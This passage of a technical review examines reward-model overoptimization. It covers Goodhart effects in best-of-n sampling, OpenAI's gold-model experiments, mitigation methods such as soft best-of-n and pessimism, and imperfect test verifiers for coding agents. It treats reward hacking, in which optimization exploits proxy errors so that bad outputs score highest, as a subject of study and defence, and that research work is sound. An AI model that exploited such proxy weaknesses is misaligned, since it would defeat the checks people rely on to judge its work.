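Kwa and colleagues had proved a related result for quality with no upper limit. They studied a chooser who keeps only outputs that score above a threshold and then raises the threshold. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is lighter than any exponential, the expected quality of the surviving outputs grows without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, their expected quality falls back to the original average. This happens because the score is the sum of quality and error, and when the error is much more prone to extremes, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error and reveals very little about quality.

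Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, meaning that the proxy score can rise without limit while true quality ends up no better than it started. They show that training can reach the same outcome with almost no KL divergence, because when the tail is heavy, rare outputs with extremely high scores can make the average score arbitrarily high.

Independent errors, however heavy their tails, do not make selection worse than random choice in the long run. They affect good and bad outputs alike, so the score eventually becomes uninformative. In the rare-flaw example, the highest scores indicate worse outputs, so selecting them is worse than choosing at random.

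It is not clear that real reward models make heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B looked roughly normal. A smaller model based on Pythia 1.4B gave roughly normal scores to random sequences of tokens, while Starling's scores for such sequences were harder to classify. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and 16,000 samples are too few to learn much about errors that occur once in a million outputs.

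This result makes the decline in quality in OpenAI's experiments harder to explain, because light-tailed errors independent of quality should not cause one. Kwa and colleagues think the errors most likely depend on quality, but they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which selection moves towards outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. Both explanations would hold if the reward model tends to overrate bad outputs of an unfamiliar kind.

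### When bad outputs have larger errors

The reassuring result for normal errors can reverse when the error depends on quality. Suppose again that half the attempts are correct. Correct attempts score 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Wrong attempts score 0 on average, but with a standard deviation of 2, perhaps because the reward model was trained on few similar mistakes. The score is still useful for comparing two attempts, since a correct attempt outscores a wrong one 67% of the time.

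Among the highest scores, however, the wider spread matters more than the lower average. An attempt that scores 2 is correct 67% of the time, compared with 45% for a score of 3 and less than 2% for a score of 5. The highest-scoring of three attempts is correct 59% of the time, better than the 50% from a random pick. With nine or more attempts, selection is worse than random. The highest-scoring attempt is correct about 40% of the time when chosen from 16, and about 16% when chosen from 64.

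Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if errors are normal but their spread varies with quality, the winner's quality approaches the level with the largest spread as the number of candidates grows. If that is the best level, more candidates eventually help. If it is below average, enough selection does worse than random choice, even though no error distribution in the model has a heavy tail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs an example in which errors have a heavy tail and tend to be largest where true quality is lowest, so maximizing the measure drives quality to its minimum.

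Selecting for higher scores can stop improving quality even when the errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs with quality between −1 and 1 receive scores with normal errors that have a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs are scored perfectly accurately. An output that scores 6 could be exceptional, but it is far more likely to be an ordinary one with a large error. Kwa and colleagues state that expected quality approaches 0 as the score rises. The correct limit appears to be 1, because the errors have the same spread for all ordinary outputs, so the highest scores among them go mostly to those with quality near 1. With either limit, expected quality stops improving, whereas with independent normal errors it would keep rising indefinitely.

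To know which case applies, a developer therefore needs to look at the quality of the top-scoring outputs, not just the overall distribution of scores. Where attempts are either right or wrong, Gui and colleagues show that the result depends on the ratio of correct to wrong attempts at the top of the ranking, divided by the same ratio among all attempts. If this value tends to infinity, selection approaches perfection as n grows. If it tends to one, the benefit of selection disappears, and if it tends to zero, the winner is eventually almost always wrong.

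### Why a test with few candidates cannot certify more

Developers can draw a pool of candidates for each task, measure their true quality and plot how the winner's quality changes with n. Even if the curve rises all the way up to the size of the pool, it may stop rising at larger n.

Suppose two scoring methods produce the same Q except in the top fraction δ of outputs. The best of n falls in that region with probability 1 − (1−δ)^n, so the expected quality under the two methods differs by at most that probability times the full range of quality. For δ = 0.0001 and 64 candidates, the difference is at most 0.64% of the range. Gui and colleagues use this to prove that for any measured curve and any tolerance, there is another Q whose curve matches the measured one within the tolerance over the tested range but eventually returns to the average quality of a random pick. A larger pool extends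 the tested range, but the same argument applies beyond it.

There may be little warning if the flaw from the earlier example is ten times rarer, appearing in one output in 10,000. The expected quality of the best of 64 would then be 1.63, compared with 1.66 without the flaw, and in a test on 1,000 tasks, sampling error alone would be nearly as large as that drop. But with 10,000 candidates, the winner's expected quality would be about −0.9.

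Heavy tails can go unnoticed in the same way. Gui and colleagues prove that if any fixed share of the errors, however small, comes from a heavy-tailed source, the quality of the selected candidate eventually falls back to the average as the number of candidates grows. For instance, a reward model might make normally distributed errors on most inputs but heavy-tailed errors on the few it cannot process properly. A smaller share only delays the decline. The decline can also come very late if the tail is only slightly heavy, as in Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which looks almost normal. In their simulations with such errors, quality was still rising at 512 candidates.

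They recommend never extrapolating a rising curve beyond the pool, and checking the scores of wrong answers directly. A developer can plot the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above each level. If the error is independent of quality, a line that steepens suggests normal errors, a straight line suggests Laplace errors, and a line that flattens suggests a heavy tail. Like the curve, the plot cannot show an error too rare to appear in the sample.

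Reading the winning outputs may reveal more than averaging their quality does. The test with 1,000 tasks and 64 candidates per task produces 64,000 outputs, and about six of them would contain the flaw that occurs once in 10,000 outputs. Each of the six would rank first in its task, and if scores are comparable between tasks, they would be the six highest-scoring outputs overall. A person who read the top 20 would then see all six, but would still have to recognize the flaw.

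## Measured overoptimization as the number of candidates grows

Whether best-of-n gets worse in practice depends on how real reward models err on the outputs they score highest, and only experiments can settle that. The founding experiment is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. They wanted to plot true quality against the amount of optimization, but the effects are small, and collecting enough human ratings for a reliable curve would have been very expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people.

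### A "gold" reward model in place of people

The team's "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models on human feedback. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters answered a broad range of written instructions, and the team recorded which answer the gold model scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for checking. The smaller models supplied the proxy scores for best-of-n sampling, and the gold score measured the true quality of the selected answers. The team scaled gold scores so that random answers have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

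On average over many questions, the winner's proxy score kept rising as the number of candidates grew, while its gold score rose and then fell. Results for single questions were much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the top-scoring answer under a proxy with 12 million parameters was "A sponge" among 10 candidates (gold score 0.48), a description of a tornado among 100 (−0.34), and an answer about potholes among 30,000 (0.55).

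The gold model thus rated potholes above the correct answer. The experiment measures how far the proxies depart from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from people. Gao and colleagues also warn that different reward models may make similar mistakes. If so, the measured gap would understate how far the proxies depart from people.

### The fitted curve and its peak

The average gold score followed a simple curve:

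R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon the rise turns into a fall. The team took the KL divergence from the formula log n − (n−1)/n. Written out, the curve is αd − βd², and its slope is α − 2βd. The slope is zero at

d = α/(2β)

where the gold score reaches its maximum of α²/(4β). At d = α/β the winner is no better than a random answer. That is twice the distance to the peak and four times the KL divergence.

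With illustrative round values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats. Solving log n − (n−1)/n = 4 gives about 147 candidates, and the winner is then one standard deviation better than a random answer. The gain disappears at 16 nats, or about 24 million candidates. The table shows the curve for this β and for values half and twice as large.

| Candidates (n) | Gold score, β = 0.125 | Gold score, β = 0.25 | Gold score, β = 0.5 |
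|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 1.13 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 1.38 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 1.69 | 0.95 | −0.52 |
| 60,000 | 1.91 | 0.66 | −1.84 |

The best number of candidates is very sensitive to β. At β = 0.25, the peak is at 147 candidates. Doubling β moves it to about 6, and halving β moves it to 24 million, because log n at the peak grows with the square of α/(2β). Stopping early loses relatively little. At half the distance to the peak, which takes a quarter of the KL divergence, the winner has three quarters of the maximum gain. With β = 0.25, six candidates give a gold score of about 0.75, and going to 147 adds only another 0.25. Someone unsure of β should probably err towards fewer candidates.

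Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 candidates, or about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the new gold scores accurately. This is better evidence than a close fit to existing data, since they could not have adjusted the form to fit the new results. They found no equally good formula for the proxy score, which rose faster at high divergences than their fits predicted.

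The shape of the curve near its start also has a mathematical explanation. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) studies gentle optimization, in which each output's probability changes by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy score. The paper proves that the gain in quality is approximately A·√KL + B·KL, the same form as OpenAI's curve. The coefficient A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and quality times the standard deviation of quality. Best-of-n reweights outputs somewhat differently, so A is only a rough guide to α, but it suggests that α = 1 corresponds to a correlation of around 0.7.

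Choi and colleagues tested the formula on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They estimated A and B from 30% of the rated items and predicted the gain on the other 70%. Using both terms gave smaller errors than using the first alone. But the tests stopped at 0.10 nats, and choosing the better of two candidates already reaches 0.19 nats. The tests therefore support only the early part of the curve, and the later decline remains untested.

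### Effects of model size and data

Larger reward models were harder to overoptimize. α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and β fell as the reward models grew. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak gold score from a reward model's size.

More comparisons helped too, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's preferences hardly better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Surprisingly, larger models did not cross the threshold much earlier. The team notes that this contradicted other results inside OpenAI and may be a quirk of the experiment.

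The team compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters as writers of the answers. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This was also unexpected, since a more capable model might find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. The comparison is weak evidence about today's models because it covered only two sizes, neither of them large by current standards.

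### Reinforcement learning against the same proxies

The team also trained the language model against the same proxies, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization. The gold score again rose and fell, but along a different curve:

R = d(α − β·log d)

The constants have different values here. Since log d grows more slowly than d, the penalty builds up more gradually. The peak comes at log d = α/β − 1. The formula cannot be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives the team tried either fitted the data worse or extrapolated worse.

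At a given KL divergence, reinforcement learning improved performance less than best-of-n did, and its performance began to decline at a higher divergence. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, compared with log n for best-of-n. Some of that divergence has no effect on the score, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is unsuitable for comparing how strongly two different methods optimize.

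The two methods looked much more alike in a plot of gold score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n. So for a given proxy score, selection was not clearly safer than training.

Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep a trained model close to the original. In this experiment, at a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect was similar to stopping training early. The team cautions that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

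Training a new reward model along the way should help more. If developers split the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, the fitted curve implies a final gold score higher by β·d·log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, neither of which the team tested.

### How much gain the preference data can support

OpenAI's experiment left the effect of data without a clean formula. Aouad and colleagues supply one, which is the full version of their limit mentioned earlier. In their model, outputs have normally distributed true quality with standard deviation σ, and a reward model learns from M comparisons between pairs of outputs. If K is the KL divergence and p is the share of outputs that are possible answers to a given prompt, then

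gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The data term follows from counting outputs. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and they give no information about any other output. A chooser can at best pick the best of those 2pM, and the best of that many normal draws is about √(2·log(2pM)) standard deviations above average.

Since best-of-n applies about log n − 1 nats, the number of candidates worth drawing should grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. The gain grows very slowly. If p is 1, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55, which raises the limit by only about 40%.

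Their experiment repeats the gold-model design with newer and larger models. Qwen3-4B-Instruct generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and pairing the answers gave up to 300,000 comparisons. Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, supplied the preferences. The team trained proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each amount of training data, the team recorded the highest average gold score at any number of candidates.

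With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. This rules out rapid growth with the amount of data, but a curve based on log M explained 99.0%. When the team added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better. The √(log M) curve had a statistically clear advantage only for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. The evidence for very slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for √(log M) specifically.

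The formula is only an upper limit, so it is compatible with the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Aouad and colleagues say that tests with human preferences and actual training still need to be done. But when they replaced best-of-n with the exponential reweighting that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would ideally produce, the results were nearly the same.

### How often quality declines in real candidate pools

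In these gold-model experiments, the proxy learns to imitate another model that is usually much larger. Gui and colleagues instead tested existing reward models on tasks where a program can check whether an answer is correct. They used a public dataset with 32 responses per prompt, which covers mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and a set of Python problems called MBPP+. Thirteen reward models scored the responses to each of the five tasks, giving 65 combinations of model and task.

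In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct at least as often as the average response. All six exceptions were in MBPP+. Only one combination showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three other reward models, selection lowered accuracy from the start. The highest-scoring of 32 responses was correct less often than a random response, by 16.5 points with Starling-7B, 17.1 with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B. Nemotron-340B is far larger than the other two, so size did not prevent the decline. The results also varied with the model that wrote the programs, and the paper does not establish what caused the reward models' errors.

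Gui and colleagues ran a more controlled test with 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics benchmarks, the harder MATH-500 and the school-level GSM8K. When four reward models were given the question and the answer together, as intended, accuracy did not clearly decline in any of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. When the models were given only the answer, accuracy clearly declined in one combination, a reward model from the Tulu project on MATH-500. Accuracy there peaked at 4 candidates instead of 64, then fell by 6.0 points by 256 candidates. Replacing the question with a placeholder in the usual format did not produce a clear decline, so the change in input format may have caused much of the drop. A developer could therefore introduce this kind of failure by accident.

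Other work also finds selection safe at modest numbers of candidates. In robot control, *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports that average success kept rising up to 32 candidate actions, though the gains beyond 8 to 16 were small.

Accuracy can also decline on tasks other than coding. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and chose among them with an open reward model called OASST. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Accuracy on GSM8K also declined with two other small reward models. Formatting may explain part of the loss, since the prompt required a particular form for the final answer and the paper's example of a bad answer chosen by the reward model doesn't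 follow it.

These results probably differ because of both the reward models and the number of candidates. Gui and colleagues report that overoptimization is rare for 13 particular reward models and pools of 32 candidates, but some of those reward models might fail at 512. A developer who uses a good reward model to choose among a few dozen answers probably faces little risk of overoptimization outside programming, but the evidence doesn't extend to thousands of candidates.

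### Choosing less strictly by the top score

Drawing fewer candidates is the simplest response to a decline. Researchers have also proposed ways to draw many candidates without always returning the top scorer.

*Soft best-of-n* draws n candidates and returns one, chosen with probability proportional to e^(λ·score). At λ = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. If two candidates score 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one is chosen 73% of the time at λ = 1 and 95% of the time at λ = 3. An exploit that barely outscores good answers is therefore not chosen every time it appears, although one with an enormous score almost always is. Unlike ordinary best-of-n, the method depends on the scale of the scores.

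Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a way to set λ or n, which they call hedging. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a set of outputs with both proxy scores and measurements of true quality. It looks for the setting at which further optimization stops helping. For ordinary best-of-n, this means differentiating the winner's expected quality with respect to n and setting the result to zero:

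∫₀¹ Q(u)·(1 + n·log u)·u^(n−1) du = 0

As before, Q(u) is the average quality at score quantile u. The factor 1 + n·log u is positive only above the quantile e^(−1/n). With 16 candidates, that quantile is about 0.94, so the condition weighs quality in the top 6% of scores against quality in the other 94%. For soft best-of-n, the equivalent condition is zero covariance between score and quality among the outputs the rule returns.

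They also introduce *Best-of-Poisson*, which generates a random number of candidates for each request, one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution, and returns the candidate with the highest score. When scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average proxy score, so its one adjustable parameter can replace the two in soft best-of-n.

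In one test, the proxy matched true quality except among the top 5% of 60,000 responses, where higher scores meant lower quality. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. Other tests used proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on preferences from a larger reward model, with a quarter of the labels wrong. When the true reward from ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as candidates were added, soft best-of-n could keep it at its peak. The best λ was zero, which means choosing at random, when the proxy was misleading throughout.

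Khalaf and colleagues state that for any bounded true reward, the expected quality of best-of-n has at most one peak or trough as n grows. This appears to be too strong. Suppose quality is 1 for outputs that score between the median and the 99th percentile or in the top 0.01%, and 0 for all others. Expected quality is then 0.92 with 5 candidates, 0.06 with 500 and 0.99 with 50,000, so it has both a peak and a trough. HedgeTune could settle on either a poor or a good turning point in such a case. Its main drawback, however, is that it needs measurements of true quality, which may come from a slower and more expensive judge.

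### Pessimism about unfamiliar outputs

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a reward model is least reliable on outputs that were rare in its training data. The paper's method, InferenceTimePessimism, maximizes the average proxy score minus a penalty for making outputs much more likely than under the original model. The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared change in probability and so penalizes large increases more heavily than KL divergence does.

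The solution to this trade-off weights each output in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff and gives no weight to outputs below the cutoff. The method approximates this distribution by randomly accepting or rejecting sampled candidates. If scores have an upper limit, there is also a limit on how many times more likely any output can become, no matter how many candidates the chooser draws.

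On GSM8K with the OASST reward model, best-of-n first improved accuracy and then reduced it for several language models, while accuracy under the pessimistic rule levelled off. Huang and colleagues prove that, past a certain point, drawing more candidates does not make their rule perform worse. In several cases the rule also reached a higher true reward than best-of-n, but someone still has to choose the strength of its penalty. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, say that in those experiments best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly performed better or needed fewer samples. The rule is therefore more useful to someone who draws too many candidates than to someone who already knows how many to draw.

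Yu and colleagues apply pessimism to each output separately, a method they call caution. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. The prediction tends to be worse on unfamiliar answers, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the proxy score and return the answer with the highest result. They train the network only on GSM8K and test it on three benchmarks. The table gives the highest accuracy reached at any number of candidates, followed by the accuracy at 512.

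| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Familiarity alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

Caution greatly reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. The paper describes accuracy on GSM8K as rising steadily with more candidates, but its table shows a fall of 1.5 points from the peak. Using familiarity alone, which means choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model's rating, beat the reward model on all three benchmarks and beat the combination of the two on two of them. OASST's scores were evidently a poor guide on these tasks, so caution might help less with a better reward model.

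The method needs no labelled answers and adds about as much computation as scoring each answer once more. It works only while the small network remains bad at predicting unfamiliar answers. Networks with a fuller architecture predicted the representations more accurately but led to lower final accuracy (78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for simpler ones). Caution would also penalize a correct answer that took an unusual approach, which could matter more on problems where typical answers are wrong.

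### A cap on the number of candidates

Gui and colleagues tested a cap on the number of candidates, chosen using held-out data. They split each task's prompts into two halves. If the top 4 of 32 responses were correct less often than average in one half, they found the best number of candidates in that half and applied it to the other. Otherwise they kept all 32.

Across all 65 combinations, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 points over the best of 32. A version of soft best-of-n that uses ranks instead of raw scores gained 0.68 points, a difference within the margin of error. In the six combinations with misleading top scores, both methods gained about 9.2 points. The cap saves computation whenever it applies, but it requires prompts with checkable answers.

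A standard measure of reward models is how often they rank a correct answer above a wrong one. This measure also predicted well where a cap would help, nearly as well as looking at the top scores directly. However, a pool of 32 candidates seldom contains the rare flaws that such a measure misses. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, selection by a proxy that ranked up to 83% of pairs correctly still led to a decline.

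### Whether plain best-of-n is suboptimal

Part of the case against plain best-of-n is mathematical. Huang and colleagues measure a reward model by its average squared error on ordinary outputs, ε², and a selection rule by how far the average true reward of its outputs falls short of an ideal chooser's. They define coverage, C, as a measure of how much more likely the ideal chooser makes its outputs, on average, than the original model does. No rule can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about ¼·√(C·ε²). The pessimistic rule matches this limit up to a constant. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n matches it only under a stricter condition, which limits the increase in probability for every output and not just on average.

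Sriraman and Block question both measures. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons, and doubling every proxy score changes the squared error but not which output best-of-n picks. Developers also often evaluate language models by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's output. Sriraman and Block therefore measure the reward model by ε, how often it disagrees with true quality about which of two ordinary outputs is better, and each selection rule by its win rate.

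On these terms, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. It can fall short of the ideal chooser in two ways. First, the n candidates may include nothing as good as the ideal chooser's output, a risk that shrinks as n grows. Second, the proxy may disagree with true quality. Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely, so it makes these disagreements at most n times as common. If the proxy is wrong about one ordinary pair in 1,000, the rate with 16 candidates is at most 1.6%. With 1,000 candidates the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing, so plain best-of-n can still get worse when n is too large.

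To prevent this, they propose picking at random from the top 1/M of scores. In the earlier rare-flaw example, which picked from above the 99th percentile, M would be 100. No output can then become much more than M times as likely as without selection, however many candidates are drawn. The rule is much simpler than the chi-squared method, which they prove can do arbitrarily worse on win rate. But M still needs tuning, as n does in plain best-of-n, and they expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice where people don't need protection against drawing too many candidates.

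The two papers are consistent. When every answer is either right or wrong, average reward and win rate are equivalent, and both papers find that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal. The two measures differ when some outputs are much better or worse than others. The examples in which best-of-n does poorly on average reward involve rare outputs with extreme true rewards, which barely change a win rate. Win rate seems the more natural measure for the style of a chat reply, but it is a poor measure for an agent that can do serious damage, because an output that deletes a user's files counts as one lost comparison, the same as an output that is slightly less clear than the one it is compared with.

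## Choosing among an agent's attempts by tests and verifiers

A reward model gives every answer a number, but developers often check a coding agent's work with tests, which an attempt either passes or fails. A developer can resample until an attempt passes and submit that one, or collect a fixed number of attempts and submit the one with the highest proxy score. The verifier's mistakes limit how well either method can do, and for resampling the limit follows from simple algebra.

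### Resampling until an attempt passes

Suppose each attempt at a task is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The verifier accepts a correct attempt with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. The chance that an attempt is correct and accepted is a = τp. The chance that the verifier accepts an attempt, right or wrong, is s = τp + f(1−p).

The agent succeeds on attempt k if the verifier rejects the first k−1 attempts and then accepts a correct one, which has probability (1−s)^(k−1)·a. Adding these up over at most N attempts gives

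success = (a/s)·(1 − (1−s)^N)

The factor in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of N attempts, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The factor a/s is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted attempts that are correct. Precision does not depend on N, so the product cannot exceed a/s however many attempts the agent makes.

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proves that the same formula holds if the chooser makes all N attempts and picks at random among the accepted ones. Attempts after the first acceptance are therefore wasted. In simulations based on programming-contest problems, stopping at the first acceptance used 5% to 25% less of the budget for about the same success.

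If an agent is right 10% of the time, and the tests accept 95% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones, then a = 0.095 and s = 0.095 + 0.045 = 0.14, so the ceiling is 0.095/0.14, or 68%.

| Attempts allowed (N) | At least one correct attempt | Submits a correct attempt | Submits a wrong attempt | Submits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 86% |
| 5 | 41% | 36% | 17% | 47% |
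| 16 | 81% | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| 30 | 96% | 67% | 32% | 1% |

With 5 attempts, the main problem is that the agent may not find a correct solution. With 30 attempts, it would almost certainly find one if it kept going, but in about a third of cases the tests accept a wrong one first.

The ceiling is easier to understand as odds. The odds that an accepted attempt is correct are p/(1−p) multiplied by τ/f, which here is 1/9 × 19, or about 2.1 to 1. Halving the false acceptance rate to 2.5% raises the ceiling to 81%, while accepting every correct attempt instead of 95% raises it only to 69%. When the agent can easily make more attempts, rejecting a correct one mostly means trying again, but accepting a wrong one ends the search. The ceiling also depends heavily on the agent. If only 1% of its attempts were correct, the same tests would give a ceiling of 16%.

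### Easy and impossible tasks together

In this model, accepted attempts on any single task are equally reliable no matter how long the search takes, but across a mixture of tasks they become less reliable as N grows.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance per attempt of solving any task in one half of its tasks, and can never solve any in the other half. The tests accept every correct attempt and 5% of wrong ones. On a solvable task, the probability s that the tests accept an attempt is 0.525, and 95% of accepted attempts are correct. On an impossible task, s is 0.05 and every accepted attempt is wrong.

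| Attempts allowed (N) | Tasks with a correct submission | Tasks with a wrong submission | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 3.8% | 87% |
| 10 | 47.6% | 22.4% | 68% |
| 50 | 47.6% | 48.5% | 50% |

By the tenth attempt, the agent has submitted something for nearly every solvable task. Almost all later submissions come from impossible tasks, where the agent keeps trying until a wrong attempt passes. Going from 10 attempts to 50 adds almost no correct submissions and more than doubles the wrong ones.

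Whether this matters depends on how much worse a wrong submission is than none. If it is no worse, the additional attempts waste only computation. If a wrong submission does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit in this example is four attempts.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied whether weak models could match strong ones by resampling, as some researchers hoped, when the verifier is imperfect. They used two collections of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, with the original tests as the verifier and much larger test suites for the same problems as a proxy for true quality. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the larger ones. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of tries, because their accepted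 programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

The problems tended to be either easy or hard for a given model. For Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues classed 58% of the HumanEval problems as easy and the rest as hard. The model's attempts were correct 87% of the time on easy problems and 13% of the time on hard ones. They put the tests' false acceptance rate at 25%. With these values, the formula gives 56% correct submissions after one attempt and at most 72% after any number. Precision falls from 84% to 72% as the number of attempts grows.

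They also measured the best number of attempts when wrong submissions carry a penalty. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a correct submission, the best limit was five or fewer attempts for all four models. With smaller penalties, it varied considerably. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of wrong submissions rose sharply with the number of attempts, but for the Code Llama models it rose slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile. They could not explain the difference. The problems are small and the models are old, so the particular limits are mainly of historical interest, but the effect of mixing tasks doesn't depend on the size of the problems or the age of the models.

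In newer data, tasks still vary widely in difficulty. Iyengar reports that all 175 agent systems with public results failed on the same 26 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and that 67 problems, including those 26, were each solved by fewer than 5% of the systems. Resampling on problems like these will mostly give incorrect solutions more chances to pass the tests.

### How often real verifiers are wrong

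A fixed set of tests can catch a smaller share of wrong programs as models improve. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rate rose almost perfectly in step with ability. Presumably a strong model's mistakes are subtler, so simple tests miss more of them.

Iyengar describes this as a replication of the 2024 result, but the two papers use "false positive" for different things. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, which is higher for weak models. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that got accepted, which is higher for strong ones. Both can be true because weak models write so many more wrong programs. If a model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its mistakes, 12% of its accepted programs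 are wrong. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the figure is only 3%, even if the tests accept 31% of its mistakes. (Both calculations assume that the tests accept every correct program.)

The 2024 experiments used tests written by people, which developers seldom have for a new bug. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well current agents write their own tests. Each agent wrote tests for 619 software issues, and the team ran these tests on 82,579 patches from various coding agents. The projects' official tests determined which patches counted as correct. The last two columns below apply the formula for a/s to the measured rates.

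| Agent that wrote the tests | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Ceiling if 10% of attempts are correct | Ceiling if 50% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 50% | 89% | 33% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 86% | 34% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 74% | 25% | 75% |

The ceilings are rough estimates because they apply average rates to a single imaginary task and treat every patch that the tests failed to reject as accepted. The team also made the benchmark deliberately hard by removing issues that test-writing agents could consistently reproduce. Still, the error rates are far higher than the 5% in the earlier example. Opus 4.8's tests accepted more correct patches than the other two sets did, but they have the lowest ceiling because they also accepted more wrong patches.

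Lu and colleagues describe a bug in the web server Caddy, which failed to start if its default setting listed several network addresses. The agent's tests caught the bug and accepted the official fix. But they did not check the order of the addresses, so they accepted a patch that failed the official tests. They also required an error message for an empty setting, which led them to reject a patch that passed the official tests. The bug report mentioned neither requirement, so some of the measured errors may reflect different interpretations of an unclear request.

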